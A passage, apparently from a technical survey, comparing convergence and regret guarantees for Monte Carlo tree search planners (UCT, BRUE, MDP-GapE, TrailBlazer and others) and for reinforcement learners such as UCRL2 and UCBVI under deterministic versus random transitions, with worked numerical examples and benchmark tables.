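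Coquelin and Munos proposed a rule of this cautious kind, in which the bonus grows exponentially with the number of levels below the node. Its regret bound does not depend on the gap and grows like $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. By their formula, a binary tree of depth 5 needs about 20 billion simulations to reduce the average loss to 0.01 with probability 95 per cent, and each further level multiplies this number by about six. They call the rule safer than UCT in the worst case, but it cannot take advantage of an easy tree. If every leaf on one side of the root were worth 0 and every leaf on the other were worth 1, the rule would still try both sides almost equally for a time exponential in $D$.

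A deterministic MDP is a stochastic MDP in which every transition has probability 1, so any guarantee that covers all stochastic MDPs must also hold on the D-chain. If a planner uses one of these rules with a fixed, moderate multiplier, then no formula based only on the depth, the number of actions and the gap can guarantee a practical number of simulations. The bounds do not show that a chain with noisy transitions would be just as hard. Orseau and Munos leave that case out because it would make the analysis much more complicated.

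### Trees where the search does well

The chain is a worst case, and the random game trees in Kocsis and Szepesvari's 2006 tests are close to the opposite. In these trees, each move has a random value, and the sum of the values along a path decides who wins. A good early move improves every position below it, so good moves also have better averages over random continuations. Kocsis and Szepesvari tested binary trees up to depth 20 and trees of depth 8 with up to eight moves per position. The number of simulations needed grew in proportion to $B^{D/2}$, the square root of the number of leaves, where $B$ is the number of moves per position and $D$ is the depth.

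UCT was also tested with random transitions, on the sailing problem, where the wind fluctuates. On grids of up to 40×40, it needed fewer simulator calls than two competing planners to bring the error of its decisions below 0.1. The leaf evaluation was the exact solution with random errors of up to 10 per cent, so the search started from very good estimates.

The binary game trees in Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, fall between these extremes. They have depth 20, and the first player can force a win by moving left at the root and making one more correct move later. Moving right leads to a *trap state*, a position from which the opponent can force a win. The other leaves on the right have an average value of 0.5, compared with 0 on the left, to make the trap tempting. The search counts as converged once the estimated value of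 the root stays above 0.7, where 1 is a certain win.

| First player's second key move | Opponent's winning moves | Simulations, lucky start | Simulations, unlucky start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Shallow | 36 | 148 |
| Shallow | Deep | 560 | 3,800 |
| Deep | Shallow | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Deep | Deep | 30,000 | 33,000 |

Even the slowest case took only about three per cent as many simulations as the tree has leaves. In a similar experiment on trees of depth 24, without a trap, the time still grew exponentially with the depth of the key moves, by a factor of about 2.4 for every two levels. This is much slower than the double exponential growth on the D-chain, where every move is a key move. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that for a single player only the number of key moves matters, not their depth.

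Part of the delay comes from averaging, because early results stay in the average long after they prove misleading. If a node has an average of 0.2 after 10,000 visits and the search then finds a certain win, raising the average to 0.7 takes another 16,667 wins.

Traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 50 grandmaster games for positions in which searches two and eight moves deep disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. They found at least one such position in 52 per cent of the games. This may explain why UCT did poorly at chess. With GNU Chess's evaluation function and 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep. AlphaZero later mastered chess with tree search and a learned evaluation. A leaf evaluation that recognises a trap early lets the search detect it closer to the root, without having to find it by sampling.

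### FrozenLake and Taxi

FrozenLake gives the most direct comparison between the provable rules and ordinary UCT under random transitions. Dam and colleagues averaged the discounted reward over 1,000 games for each setting. The exact optimum, from the Bellman equations for the standard 4×4 map with a discount factor of 0.99, is 0.542. (A limit on the length of a game would lower it slightly.)

| Simulations per move | UCT, logarithmic bonus | Polynomial bonus, plain average | Polynomial bonus, power mean $p = 2$ |
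|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 16,384 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 65,536 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 131,072 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 262,144 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first two result columns differ only in the bonus, and their scores are nearly the same up to 131,072 simulations, even though only one of the two rules has a proof for random transitions. At 16,384 simulations the power mean had a clear lead, so changing how the search combines values helped more than changing how it explores. The highest score at the largest budget was 0.50, with $p = 2.2$. The theorem's best rate does not cover that value of $p$ when the tree has two or more levels of decisions.

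None of the programs in this test used the constants from the proofs. For each method, Dam and colleagues tried six multipliers between 0.25 and 1.5 and kept the best, which was between 1.0 and 1.5. On the larger 8×8 map, with 131,072 simulations, UCT and the plain average both scored 0.29, and the power mean with $p = 2$ scored 0.33.

The Taxi scores are too noisy for this kind of comparison. With the plain average, for example, the score fell from 2.22 at 2,048 simulations to 1.52 at 8,192, even though there is no reason to think the extra simulations made the planner worse.

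The FrozenLake scores allow a rough estimate of the constant in the theorem's bound. With the polynomial bonus and the plain average, the shortfall from the optimum was 0.192 at 32,768 simulations per move, then 0.132, 0.092 and 0.062 as the number doubled three times. Each doubling multiplied the shortfall by about 0.7, close to the $1/\sqrt2$ expected from an $n^{-1/2}$ rate. This agreement is only suggestive, because the theorem concerns the estimated value of the root and not the score in play. If the trend continues, the shortfall is about $32/\sqrt n$, and a shortfall of 0.01 would require about ten million simulations per move. For the tree of depth 5 with a gap of 0.1, the corresponding constant in the proof is about $10^{146}$.

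Such a curve is more useful than the theorem for choosing a number of simulations, but it can mislead. UCT's score on FrozenLake levels off at 0.44, and only the exact solution shows that a better policy exists. On a D-chain of depth 32, the curve would level off near 0.97, the value of the first exit, and would look converged for longer than any computer could run.

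## Does low regret during the search mean a good final action?

Low regret during the search makes a good final action likely, but it also limits how reliable the choice can be. A search with low regret spends few simulations on actions that look bad, so it has little data to show that one of them is actually the best. In the worst case, its chance of recommending the wrong action shrinks only polynomially with the number of simulations. Planners that explore more evenly can make that chance shrink exponentially. Some of these planners have proofs that cover random transitions, with far smaller constants than the proofs for UCT.

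### The conflict between the two regrets

A planner's simulated trials take only time, so if it recommends arm $J_n$ after $n$ trials, its loss is the simple regret $r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) shows that cumulative regret bounds simple regret from above and below.

Low cumulative regret limits simple regret. If the planner recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, the expected simple regret equals $R_n/n$. For two arms with means 0.55 and 0.45, UCB1's regret bound after a million pulls is 1,106, so the expected simple regret is at most 0.0011 and the chance of recommending the worse arm is at most 1.1 per cent.

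There is also a floor. Suppose a rule keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times $f(n)$ for every set of arms that pay 0 or 1. Bubeck and colleagues prove that any three or more such arms, with different means below 1, have an order in which

$$\mathbb E[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D f(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $D$ depends on the arms. This holds however the rule makes its final choice. For UCB1, $f(n) = \ln n$ and the floor is a power of $1/n$. A rule that samples every arm equally has $f(n) = n$, so its simple regret can fall exponentially.

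The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms both give zero reward on every pull. The two arms cannot be told apart from such data, so in at least one of their two possible orders the rule recommends a wrong arm at least half the time. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with the number of pulls of the two arms, but a rule with low regret soon stops pulling arms that give no reward, which limits the fall. The order matters because a rule that always recommends the first arm is right whenever the best arm comes first.

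The losing streak that prevents exponential concentration in UCT also prevents it with only two arms. The streak occurs with probability about $n^{-7.9}$ and leaves the worse arm with both the higher average and most of the pulls, so UCB1 recommends that arm. If we instead sample the arms uniformly and recommend the one with the higher average, the probability of error is at most $e^{-\Delta^2 n/2} = e^{-0.005n}$.

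| Pulls | Uniform sampling: chance of error at most | UCB1: chance of error at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | $10^{-24}$ |
| 10,000 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | $10^{-32}$ |
| 100,000 | $10^{-217}$ | $10^{-39}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-2171}$ | $10^{-47}$ |

The two columns cross at about 15,000 pulls. Beyond that point, uniform sampling is certain to be better, but both chances of error are already too small to matter. The conflict is more relevant with a smaller bonus. At half the usual bonus, the columns cross at about 3,200 pulls, where both chances of error are near $10^{-7}$.

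With many arms, uniform sampling can do much worse than UCB sampling for a long time. Bubeck and colleagues simulated 20 arms and found UCB sampling better at moderate numbers of pulls, because uniform sampling gives each arm only a twentieth of them. *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports four standard bandit tests with budgets of 150 to 1,200 pulls, in which uniform sampling recommended a wrong arm in 29 to 39 per cent of runs, more often than any other method tested.

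*Best-arm identification* is the branch of bandit theory concerned with the final choice. Its methods sample clearly worse arms less, or drop them, and sample the close contenders heavily. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, these methods can reach a simple regret of order $e^{-cn/(h\ln K)}$, where $h$ is the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the worse arms, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the exponent. Uniform sampling has $K/\Delta^2$ in place of $h\ln K$. If one of 20 arms has a gap of 0.1 and 18 have a gap of 0.4, then $h\ln K$ is about 640 and $K/\Delta^2$ is 2,000.

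### From the root average to the recommended action

UCT's guarantee for random transitions is that the error in the average payoff at the root falls like $n^{-1/2}$. What this implies for the final action depends on how the program chooses that action. Feldman and Domshlak point out that UCT never had a properly specified rule for this choice, and that different programs take the action with the highest average, the most visits or the highest index.

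The easiest rule to analyse is to recommend each action with a probability equal to its share of the visits. Let $T_a$ be the number of simulations that start with action $a$. Each of them follows some policy, so its expected payoff is at most $Q^*(s_0,a)$, apart from a leaf error of at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon_0$. The root average therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\widehat V_n] \le \sum_a \frac{\mathbb E[T_a]}{n}\,Q^*(s_0,a) + \gamma^H\varepsilon_0.$$

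The sum is the expected value of the recommended action. The guarantee implies that $\mathbb E[\widehat V_n]$ is at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$ below $V^*(s_0)$, so the expected simple regret is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$. The most visited action has at least $n/K$ of the visits, so the loss from recommending it is at most $K$ times the average loss per simulation at the root. This argument does not work for power means with $p$ above 1, which can exceed the average payoff.

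Choosing the action with the highest average has no such bound, because an action tried only a few times can have a high average by luck. Bubeck and colleagues also prove weaker guarantees for this rule than for choosing the most visited action under UCB sampling. In their simulations, however, choosing the highest average worked better.

Dividing a bound on expected simple regret by the gap gives a bound on the chance of error. The gap at the start of the 4×4 FrozenLake map is 0.014, so guaranteeing a chance of error below 5 per cent in this way requires a bound on expected simple regret below 0.0007. Even if the constant in the $n^{-1/2}$ rate were 1, reaching that bound would take about two million simulations. If an agent replans at every step and each choice has a simple regret of up to $r$, the total discounted loss can reach $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20r$ at $\gamma = 0.95$.

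Conversely, a poor root average need not mean a poor choice. If a planner samples the two arms above equally, its overall average stays near 0.50, which is 0.05 below the value of the best arm, however long it runs, but it almost never recommends the wrong arm. A planner meant to choose a good final action can therefore do without an accurate root average, as long as it estimates the actions separately.

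### Sparse sampling and its lower bound

The sparse-sampling planner of Kearns, Mansour and Ng works this way throughout the tree. With $C$ draws of the next state for each action, *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives its recursion as

$$\widehat Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\widehat V_{d-1}(s_i'), \qquad \widehat V_{d-1}(s) = \max_a \widehat Q_{d-1}(s,a).$$

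If every draw needs its own subtree, the tree has $(KC)^H$ leaves for a horizon of $H$ steps. If an action has at most $M$ possible next states, repeated draws can share a subtree. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020) show in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* that the planner then needs on the order of $H^5(MK)^H/\varepsilon^2$ simulator calls, up to logarithmic factors, to recommend an action with simple regret at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. With two actions, three next states, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 2.4 billion calls, leaving out the constant.

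Kearns and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Any planner that knows the MDP only through a generative model, and has to be near-optimal in every MDP, needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even when transitions are deterministic. Take a binary tree of depth $H$ in which one leaf, chosen at random, has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Checking a leaf without reward rules out only that leaf. The planner's best strategy is to search one side of the root and recommend the other side if it finds nothing. After checking $m$ leaves, up to half of the total, it recommends the correct first move with probability $1/2 + m/2^H$. At depth 20, checking 100,000 leaves raises that probability from 50 to only 60 per cent.

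A planner can avoid this bound if different paths lead to the same states, which never happens in the binary tree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best possible number of calls for a finite MDP grows linearly with the number of states and polynomially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) seeks to avoid exponential growth in MDPs with continuous states. It draws on importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

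### Recursive UCB sampling and BRUE

Chang and colleagues' 2005 depth-first planner runs $N$ UCB1 trials in each state, and each trial starts $N$ new trials in the next state. This keeps the arms stationary, so the bias of the root value is of order $H\ln N/N$. The argument from visit shares turns this into a bound on simple regret.

To keep the arms stationary, the planner never reuses what it learned below a state on an earlier visit. It makes about $N^H$ simulator calls, which is ten billion for $N = 100$ and $H = 5$. It also returns no answer if interrupted early.

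Feldman and Domshlak trace UCT's slow rate to a double demand on its simulations. Below the root, a planner has to find the best action in each state and also estimate that action's value, which the state above needs. UCT uses every simulation for both purposes. To show what separating them can achieve, Feldman and Domshlak first treat every complete policy as one arm. A policy prescribes an action for each state that can occur, so with two actions, three next states and five steps there are $2^{121}$ of them. The planner picks actions at random and uses each simulation to update all policies that agree with it. Its simple regret falls exponentially once

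$$n > (K^2M)^H\cdot 4\Bigl(\frac{H}{\Delta}\Bigr)^2\ln K.$$

With a gap of 0.1, the threshold in this example is 1.7 billion simulations. No program could store that many policies, so their practical planner, BRUE, uses the same idea but stores its statistics in a tree. In each simulation, it acts at random down to a chosen depth and then follows the actions that look best. The result updates only the action taken at that depth, so exploratory moves further down do not distort its value. With random transitions, BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially after about $H^4(MK)^H/\Delta^2$ calls, according to Jonsson and colleagues.

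### Best-arm identification at the root

A planner can also keep confidence intervals and stop searching once they determine which action to choose. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) applies this method to two-player games with deterministic moves and random leaf payoffs. Each leaf has an interval that contains its mean payoff with high probability. At a node where the player moves, the lower limit is the highest of the children's lower limits, and the upper limit is the highest of their upper limits. At the opponent's nodes, each limit is the lowest of the children's corresponding limits. If every leaf interval contains its leaf's mean, every interval higher in the tree contains its node's true value.

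At the root, the program compares the move it currently rates best with the alternative that has the highest upper confidence limit. It picks whichever of the two has the wider confidence interval, follows the most plausible line of play from there to a leaf, and samples that leaf. It stops when the alternative's upper limit exceeds the best-rated move's lower limit by less than $\varepsilon$. For a tree with 32 leaves that all have a gap of 0.1, the full bound gives about 475,000 leaf evaluations to identify the best move with 95 per cent probability.

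This method chooses when to stop. A program with a fixed budget has to discard options before it is sure about them, which in a game can make a move look better than it is. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, worth 0.2 and 0.7 to the player. The move is worth 0.2, but if the program discards the first reply, the move appears to be worth 0.7. Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026), in *$\varepsilon$-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid this with a rule that sometimes removes a move along with all its replies. They prove that the probability of choosing a move more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best falls exponentially with the budget. The proof covers games with one move followed by one reply and no chance nodes.

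MDP-GapE, the planner of Jonsson and colleagues, extends this approach to random transitions by adding confidence sets for the transition probabilities. It calculates an action's upper limit from the most favourable probabilities in the set and its lower limit from the least favourable. In each simulation, it chooses between the favourite and the challenger for the first action, then takes the action with the highest upper limit at each later step.

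The number of simulations has a bound of order

$$\sum_{a}\frac{(MK)^{H-1}}{\max(\Delta_a,\Delta,\varepsilon)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that grows with $MH$. Here $\Delta_a$ is the gap of root action $a$ and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap at the root. The user sets $\varepsilon$ and the permitted chance of error, and the program needs no advance knowledge of the gaps. Unlike in UCT's theorem, ties do no harm either, since $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator positive.

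For two actions, three next states, five steps, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a root gap of 0.1, the proof shows that about $1.4\times10^{12}$ simulations are enough for 95 per cent confidence, which would take 17 days at a million simulations per second. The corresponding bound for UCT is vacuous below $4\times10^{291}$ simulations, even with deterministic transitions. The number of simulations the proof requires grows exponentially with the horizon, instead of doubly exponentially as for UCT, including on the D-chain.

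Jonsson and colleagues tested MDP-GapE on 200 random MDPs with five actions, two next states per action and a discount factor of 0.7. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it stopped after a median of 340,000 simulator calls and a maximum of 2.3 million. Sparse sampling would need $3\times10^{16}$. The largest simple regret in any run was 0.003, below the permitted 0.2. The program used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover these runs, but the small regrets suggest that even these intervals were wider than necessary.

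### TrailBlazer and exponential guarantees from 2026

Most of the planners above with explicit finite bounds need a limited number of next states, but TrailBlazer does not. This planner, introduced in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016), estimates the value of the root to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability. Each node's estimate has a limit on its bias and a limit on its noise, both set by the node's parent. The noise limit is given as the number of samples whose average would be equally noisy. A chance node can use noisy values from its next states because the noise averages out across them, so computing each value precisely would waste calls. At a node where the planner chooses an action, it first narrows down the candidates. Once a single candidate is left, the planner estimates its value only as precisely as the node's parent requires.

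If the gaps along near-optimal paths stay above some positive minimum, the expected number of calls grows only like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many next states. This is the same rate as for estimating a plain average. TrailBlazer could therefore handle the robot with Gaussian noise in its movements, which UCT's theorem excludes. Its guarantee concerns the root value, but a user can choose an action by estimating the value of each root action to within $\varepsilon/2$ and taking the highest. The simple regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ if all the estimates are that accurate. The recursion is slow in practice, and in tests by Jonsson and colleagues, TrailBlazer did not finish even for $\varepsilon = 1$.

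SmoothCruiser, the algorithm in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026), needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ calls, and the exponent does not depend on the discount factor. It achieves this by adding a reward for random choices to the objective, which can change the best action. In Painter and colleagues' chain, for example, a search with such a reward recommended the wrong move.

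VarDE, the method of Luong and colleagues, samples where one more observation would most reduce the variance of the final comparison. At each node, it replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version with temperature $\tau$. It gives an action more simulations if the action's payoffs vary more and if a change in its estimate would affect the smooth maximum more. Luong and colleagues prove that, under random transitions, the chance of recommending a wrong root action falls exponentially in the number of simulations. In tests on sailing and FrozenLake, VarDE's recommendations had higher estimated values than those of UCT and five other methods.

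The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and they can be very unfavourable. In the long run, VarDE samples an arm in proportion to $e^{\hat\mu/\tau}$ times the standard deviation of its rewards. For the arms with means 0.55 and 0.45, with a temperature of 0.05 and ten initial pulls each, the better arm loses all ten with probability 0.0003. Its estimated mean is then 0.45 below the other arm's, and even with equal variance estimates VarDE does not sample it again for about 85,000 pulls. UCB1 would return to it much sooner. An exponential rate with a small constant can therefore be less reliable than a polynomial one at any number of simulations a program will actually run.

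### What randomness costs in optimistic planning

Optimistic planning makes it possible to compare deterministic and random problems in the same terms. In *Optimistic Planning of Deterministic Systems* (2008), Hren and Munos consider rewards between 0 and 1 without noise. A path of length $d$ has a known reward so far, and the rest can add at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. The planner always extends the path with the highest possible total. It never extends a path whose possible total is below the optimum, so the difficulty depends on the number of paths that remain plausible. If there are about $\kappa^d$ of them at depth $d$, then $n$ extensions reach a depth of about $\ln n/\ln\kappa$, and the simple regret is of order

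$$\gamma^{\ln n/\ln\kappa} = n^{-\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln\kappa}.$$

The branching factor $\kappa$ lies between 1 and the number of actions $K$. At $\kappa = 1$ the formula no longer applies, and the regret falls exponentially. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) shows that another algorithm, SequOOL, matches these rates up to logarithmic factors.

Bubeck and Munos treated random rewards and transitions in *Open Loop Optimistic Planning* (2010). An *open-loop plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what happens. The planner estimates the value of each sequence from samples, and sampling noise falls no faster than $n^{-1/2}$. According to the rates Grill and colleagues give, the simple regret is of order $n^{-\min(1/2,\;\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln\kappa)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

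The two rates agree when $\kappa\gamma^2 \ge 1$. The planner then has so many plausible sequences to tell apart that sampling noise no longer limits how fast the regret falls. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this happens when $\kappa$ is at least about 1.23. Ignoring constants, reducing the simple regret to 0.01 at $\kappa = 1.1$ takes about 65 trials in a deterministic problem and 10,000 in a random one. At $\kappa = 1.5$, both take about 50 million trials.

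Randomness seems to add little difficulty here because the open-loop planner solves an easier problem, choosing only among fixed sequences of actions. Suppose action R leads to C or D with equal probability. In C the agent must go left to win, and in D it must go right. An agent that observes the state before choosing always wins, so R is worth 1. Every fixed sequence that starts with R wins only half the time, so the open-loop planner values R at 0.5. If another action guarantees 0.6, the planner recommends it and loses 0.4, however many simulations it runs. Replanning after each step does not help, because the first action is already wrong.

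A plan that reacts to outcomes needs an action for every state that might occur, so the number of possible policies grows with the number of next states. With two actions, three next states and five steps, there are 32 open-loop plans and $2^{121}$ policies. TrailBlazer's general bound on the number of calls for such policies has the exponent $\ln(M\kappa)/\ln(1/\gamma)$, compared with $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)$ for the open-loop bound, with a minimum of 2 in both cases. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 1.1$, going from one next state to three raises the exponent from 2 to 11.3. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for problems with clear gaps shows that this increase is not always necessary.

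The table lists the guarantees for $K$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps, with at most $M$ next states where that number is finite. For discounted problems, the effective horizon is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$.

| Algorithm | Transitions allowed | Quantity bounded | Dependence on horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT with polynomial bonus | Random, finite $M$ | Error of the root average | Constants grow doubly exponentially in $H$ |
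| Sparse sampling | Random | Simple regret, root value | $H^5(MK)^H/\varepsilon^2$ calls for finite $M$ |
| Recursive UCB sampling | Random | Bias of the root value | $N^H$ calls for a bias of order $H\ln N/N$ |
| BRUE | Random, finite $M$ | Simple regret | About $H^4(MK)^H/\Delta^2$ calls, then exponential decay |
| Best-arm identification in game trees | Deterministic, random leaf payoffs | Chance of simple regret above $\varepsilon$ | Grows with the number of leaves, up to $K^H$ |
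| MDP-GapE | Random, finite $M$ | Chance of simple regret above $\varepsilon$ | About $H^2M(MK)^{H-1}$ calls per root action, divided by the squared gap or $\varepsilon^2$ |
| TrailBlazer | Random, finite or infinite $M$ | Error of the root value | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\max(2,\,\ln(M\kappa)/\ln(1/\gamma))}$ for finite $M$; $1/\varepsilon^2$ with clear gaps |
| Optimistic planning | Deterministic | Simple regret | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)}$ |
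| Open-loop optimistic planning | Random | Simple regret against the best fixed sequence | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\max(2,\,\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma))}$ |
| VarDE (2026) | Random, finite state set | Chance of a wrong root action | Exponential decay in $n$, with unspecified constants |

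## What do random transitions cost when they must be learned?

An agent without a simulator has to learn in the real system, where it can try actions only in the states it reaches and loses actual reward whenever it takes a suboptimal action. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, the agent's total loss can stay below a constant however long it runs. If transitions are random, the worst-case loss grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Between these extremes, the loss depends on how much the total reward varies by chance.

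Papers on this problem write $S$ for the number of states, $A$ for the number of actions in each state and $H$ for the number of steps in an episode, after which the agent starts again. $K$ is the number of episodes, not the number of arms as in bandit theory, and $T = KH$. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\bigr),$$

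where $s_1^k$ is the state in which the episode starts.

### Deterministic transitions

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) considers an agent that knows neither the transitions nor the rewards, but knows that both are deterministic. In the simplest version of the algorithm, every action starts with an infinite estimated value. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. After the episode, it replaces each estimate it used with the observed reward plus the highest estimate in the next state.

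The loss stops growing because the agent can only fall short of the optimum while it still has values to learn. If it already knows the exact value of every action it chooses in an episode, the whole episode is optimal. Otherwise, all its choices after the last action of unknown value are optimal and have known values, so it learns the exact value of that action too. There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, so at most $SAH$ episodes fall short of the optimum. With three states, three actions and ten steps, that is 90 episodes, and the total loss is at most 900 if each reward lies between 0 and 1.

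Optimism matters even when transitions are deterministic. Wen and Van Roy describe a chain of $S$ states in which one action moves forward, the other moves back, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and explores at random needs $2^{S-1}$ episodes on average to find the reward. With 20 states and 20 steps per episode, that is 524,288 episodes, while the optimistic agent has at most 800 suboptimal episodes.

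Random rewards make the problem harder. Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* studies a single unbroken run with deterministic transitions and noisy rewards. Any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle of states, so the aim is to find the cycle with the highest average reward. The algorithm, UCycle, first learns all the transitions by trying every action once in each state, which takes at most $S^2A$ steps. It then adds a UCB1-style bonus to the average reward of each action and follows the cycle that looks best. Its expected regret is of order $SA\log T/\Delta$, plus a smaller term for moving between cycles, where $\Delta$ is the gap in average reward between the best cycle and the next best.

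With three states, three actions, a gap of 0.1 and a confidence parameter of 0.05, the full bound for a million steps is about 65,700. Learning the transitions accounts for at most 27 of this, and nearly all the rest comes from noise in the rewards. In *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, Tranos and Proutiere (2021) prove problem-dependent logarithmic lower bounds for deterministic transitions.

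An agent in an MDP also has to limit how often it changes its plan. Ortner gives an example with two states. In each state, the agent can stay and earn a reward of 1/2, or switch to the other state and earn nothing. If it always goes where the upper confidence bound is higher, it switches every third step and keeps losing a third of the reward. UCycle avoids this by following a cycle until it has doubled the number of times it has taken one of the cycle's actions.

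### From one visit to hundreds

If an action can lead to several states, one visit no longer reveals its effect. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of one outcome to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

visits. For an accuracy of 0.01, it takes about 18,400. The agent also has to travel back to the state for each new visit.

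The learner does not need this accuracy everywhere, since a clearly bad action can stay poorly understood. UCRL2, the algorithm in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), decides where to learn more by considering every MDP consistent with the data. For each action, the true transition probabilities should lie within an L1 distance of $\sqrt{14S\ln(2At/\delta)/N}$ of the observed frequencies, where $N$ is the number of tries by step $t$ and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. UCRL2 picks the most favourable MDP in this set and follows its best policy, recomputing both when the number of tries of some action has doubled.

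Suppose action R has led to a good state C in 800 of 1,000 tries and to a bad state D in the rest. With three states, three actions, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the permitted L1 distance is 0.77. UCRL2 may therefore move up to 0.38 of the probability from bad states to good ones. Because D's observed probability is only 0.2, UCRL2 still treats R as if it always led to C.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret of UCRL2 is at most

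$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Here $D$ is the *diameter* of the MDP, the largest average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another. For any algorithm, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $T$, apart from the logarithm, but differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$.

### One episode of UCBVI

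Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, closed most of the corresponding gap for problems with episodes. Their algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), assumes known, deterministic rewards between 0 and 1 and the same transition probabilities at every step of an episode. The transitions are therefore the only thing to learn. Before each episode, UCBVI combines all the data so far as follows:

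1. It estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, $\hat P(y\mid x,a) = N(x,a,y)/N(x,a)$.
2. It calculates a bonus for each action. In the simpler version this is $b(x,a) = 7HL/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, where $L$ is the logarithm of $5SAT/\delta$.
3. It plans backwards from the last step, using $Q_h(x,a) = \min\{H,\; R(x,a) + \sum_y \hat P(y\mid x,a)V_{h+1}(y) + b(x,a)\}$ and taking $V_h(x)$ to be the highest of these values in state $x$. An untried action gets the value $H$, the largest possible total reward. Estimates can only go down from one episode to the next.
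4. It takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ at every step of the episode and records the transitions.

UCRL2 searches for the most favourable transition probabilities, whereas UCBVI adds one number to the estimated value. The proof for UCBVI therefore only has to control the error in the average value of the next state, rather than the errors in all $S$ probabilities. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

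UCBVI also pools all visits to a state, however the agent got there, which the convergence proofs for tree search do not allow. Pooling is safe here because UCBVI averages only the next states, and each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Its regret bound is therefore polynomial in $S$, $A$ and the horizon $H$.

### Adding up the bonuses

The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, every $V_h$ is at least the true optimal value. The regret in an episode is then at most the optimistic value minus the policy's true value. Each step along the agent's path adds to this difference the bonus, an estimation error no larger than the bonus, and noise that mostly cancels over time.

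The agent's $n$-th try of an action contributes a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If it tries the action $N$ times in total, these contributions add up to at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \le 2\sqrt N.$$

The $SA$ state-action pairs have $T$ visits in total. The sum of the square roots is largest when every pair has the same number of visits, which gives $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by the size of the bonus gives regret of order $HL\sqrt{SAT}$.

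Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the product of the estimated probabilities and the estimated values, because both come from the same data. Azar and colleagues therefore apply it to the true optimal values, which are fixed, and bound the remainder separately. The remainder enlarges the error by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$ per step, or at most $e$ over a whole episode. It also adds a term of order $H^2S^2AL^2$, which does not grow with $\sqrt T$.

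### Lower bounds and their conventions

Every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least on the order of $\sqrt T$. After $n$ tries, an agent cannot reliably detect a difference in value much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, and the hardest MDP for a given $T$ has differences of about that size. Ortner shows that noisy rewards have the same effect when transitions are deterministic. For UCBVI, however, the rewards are known, so the whole $\sqrt T$ term comes from the random transitions.

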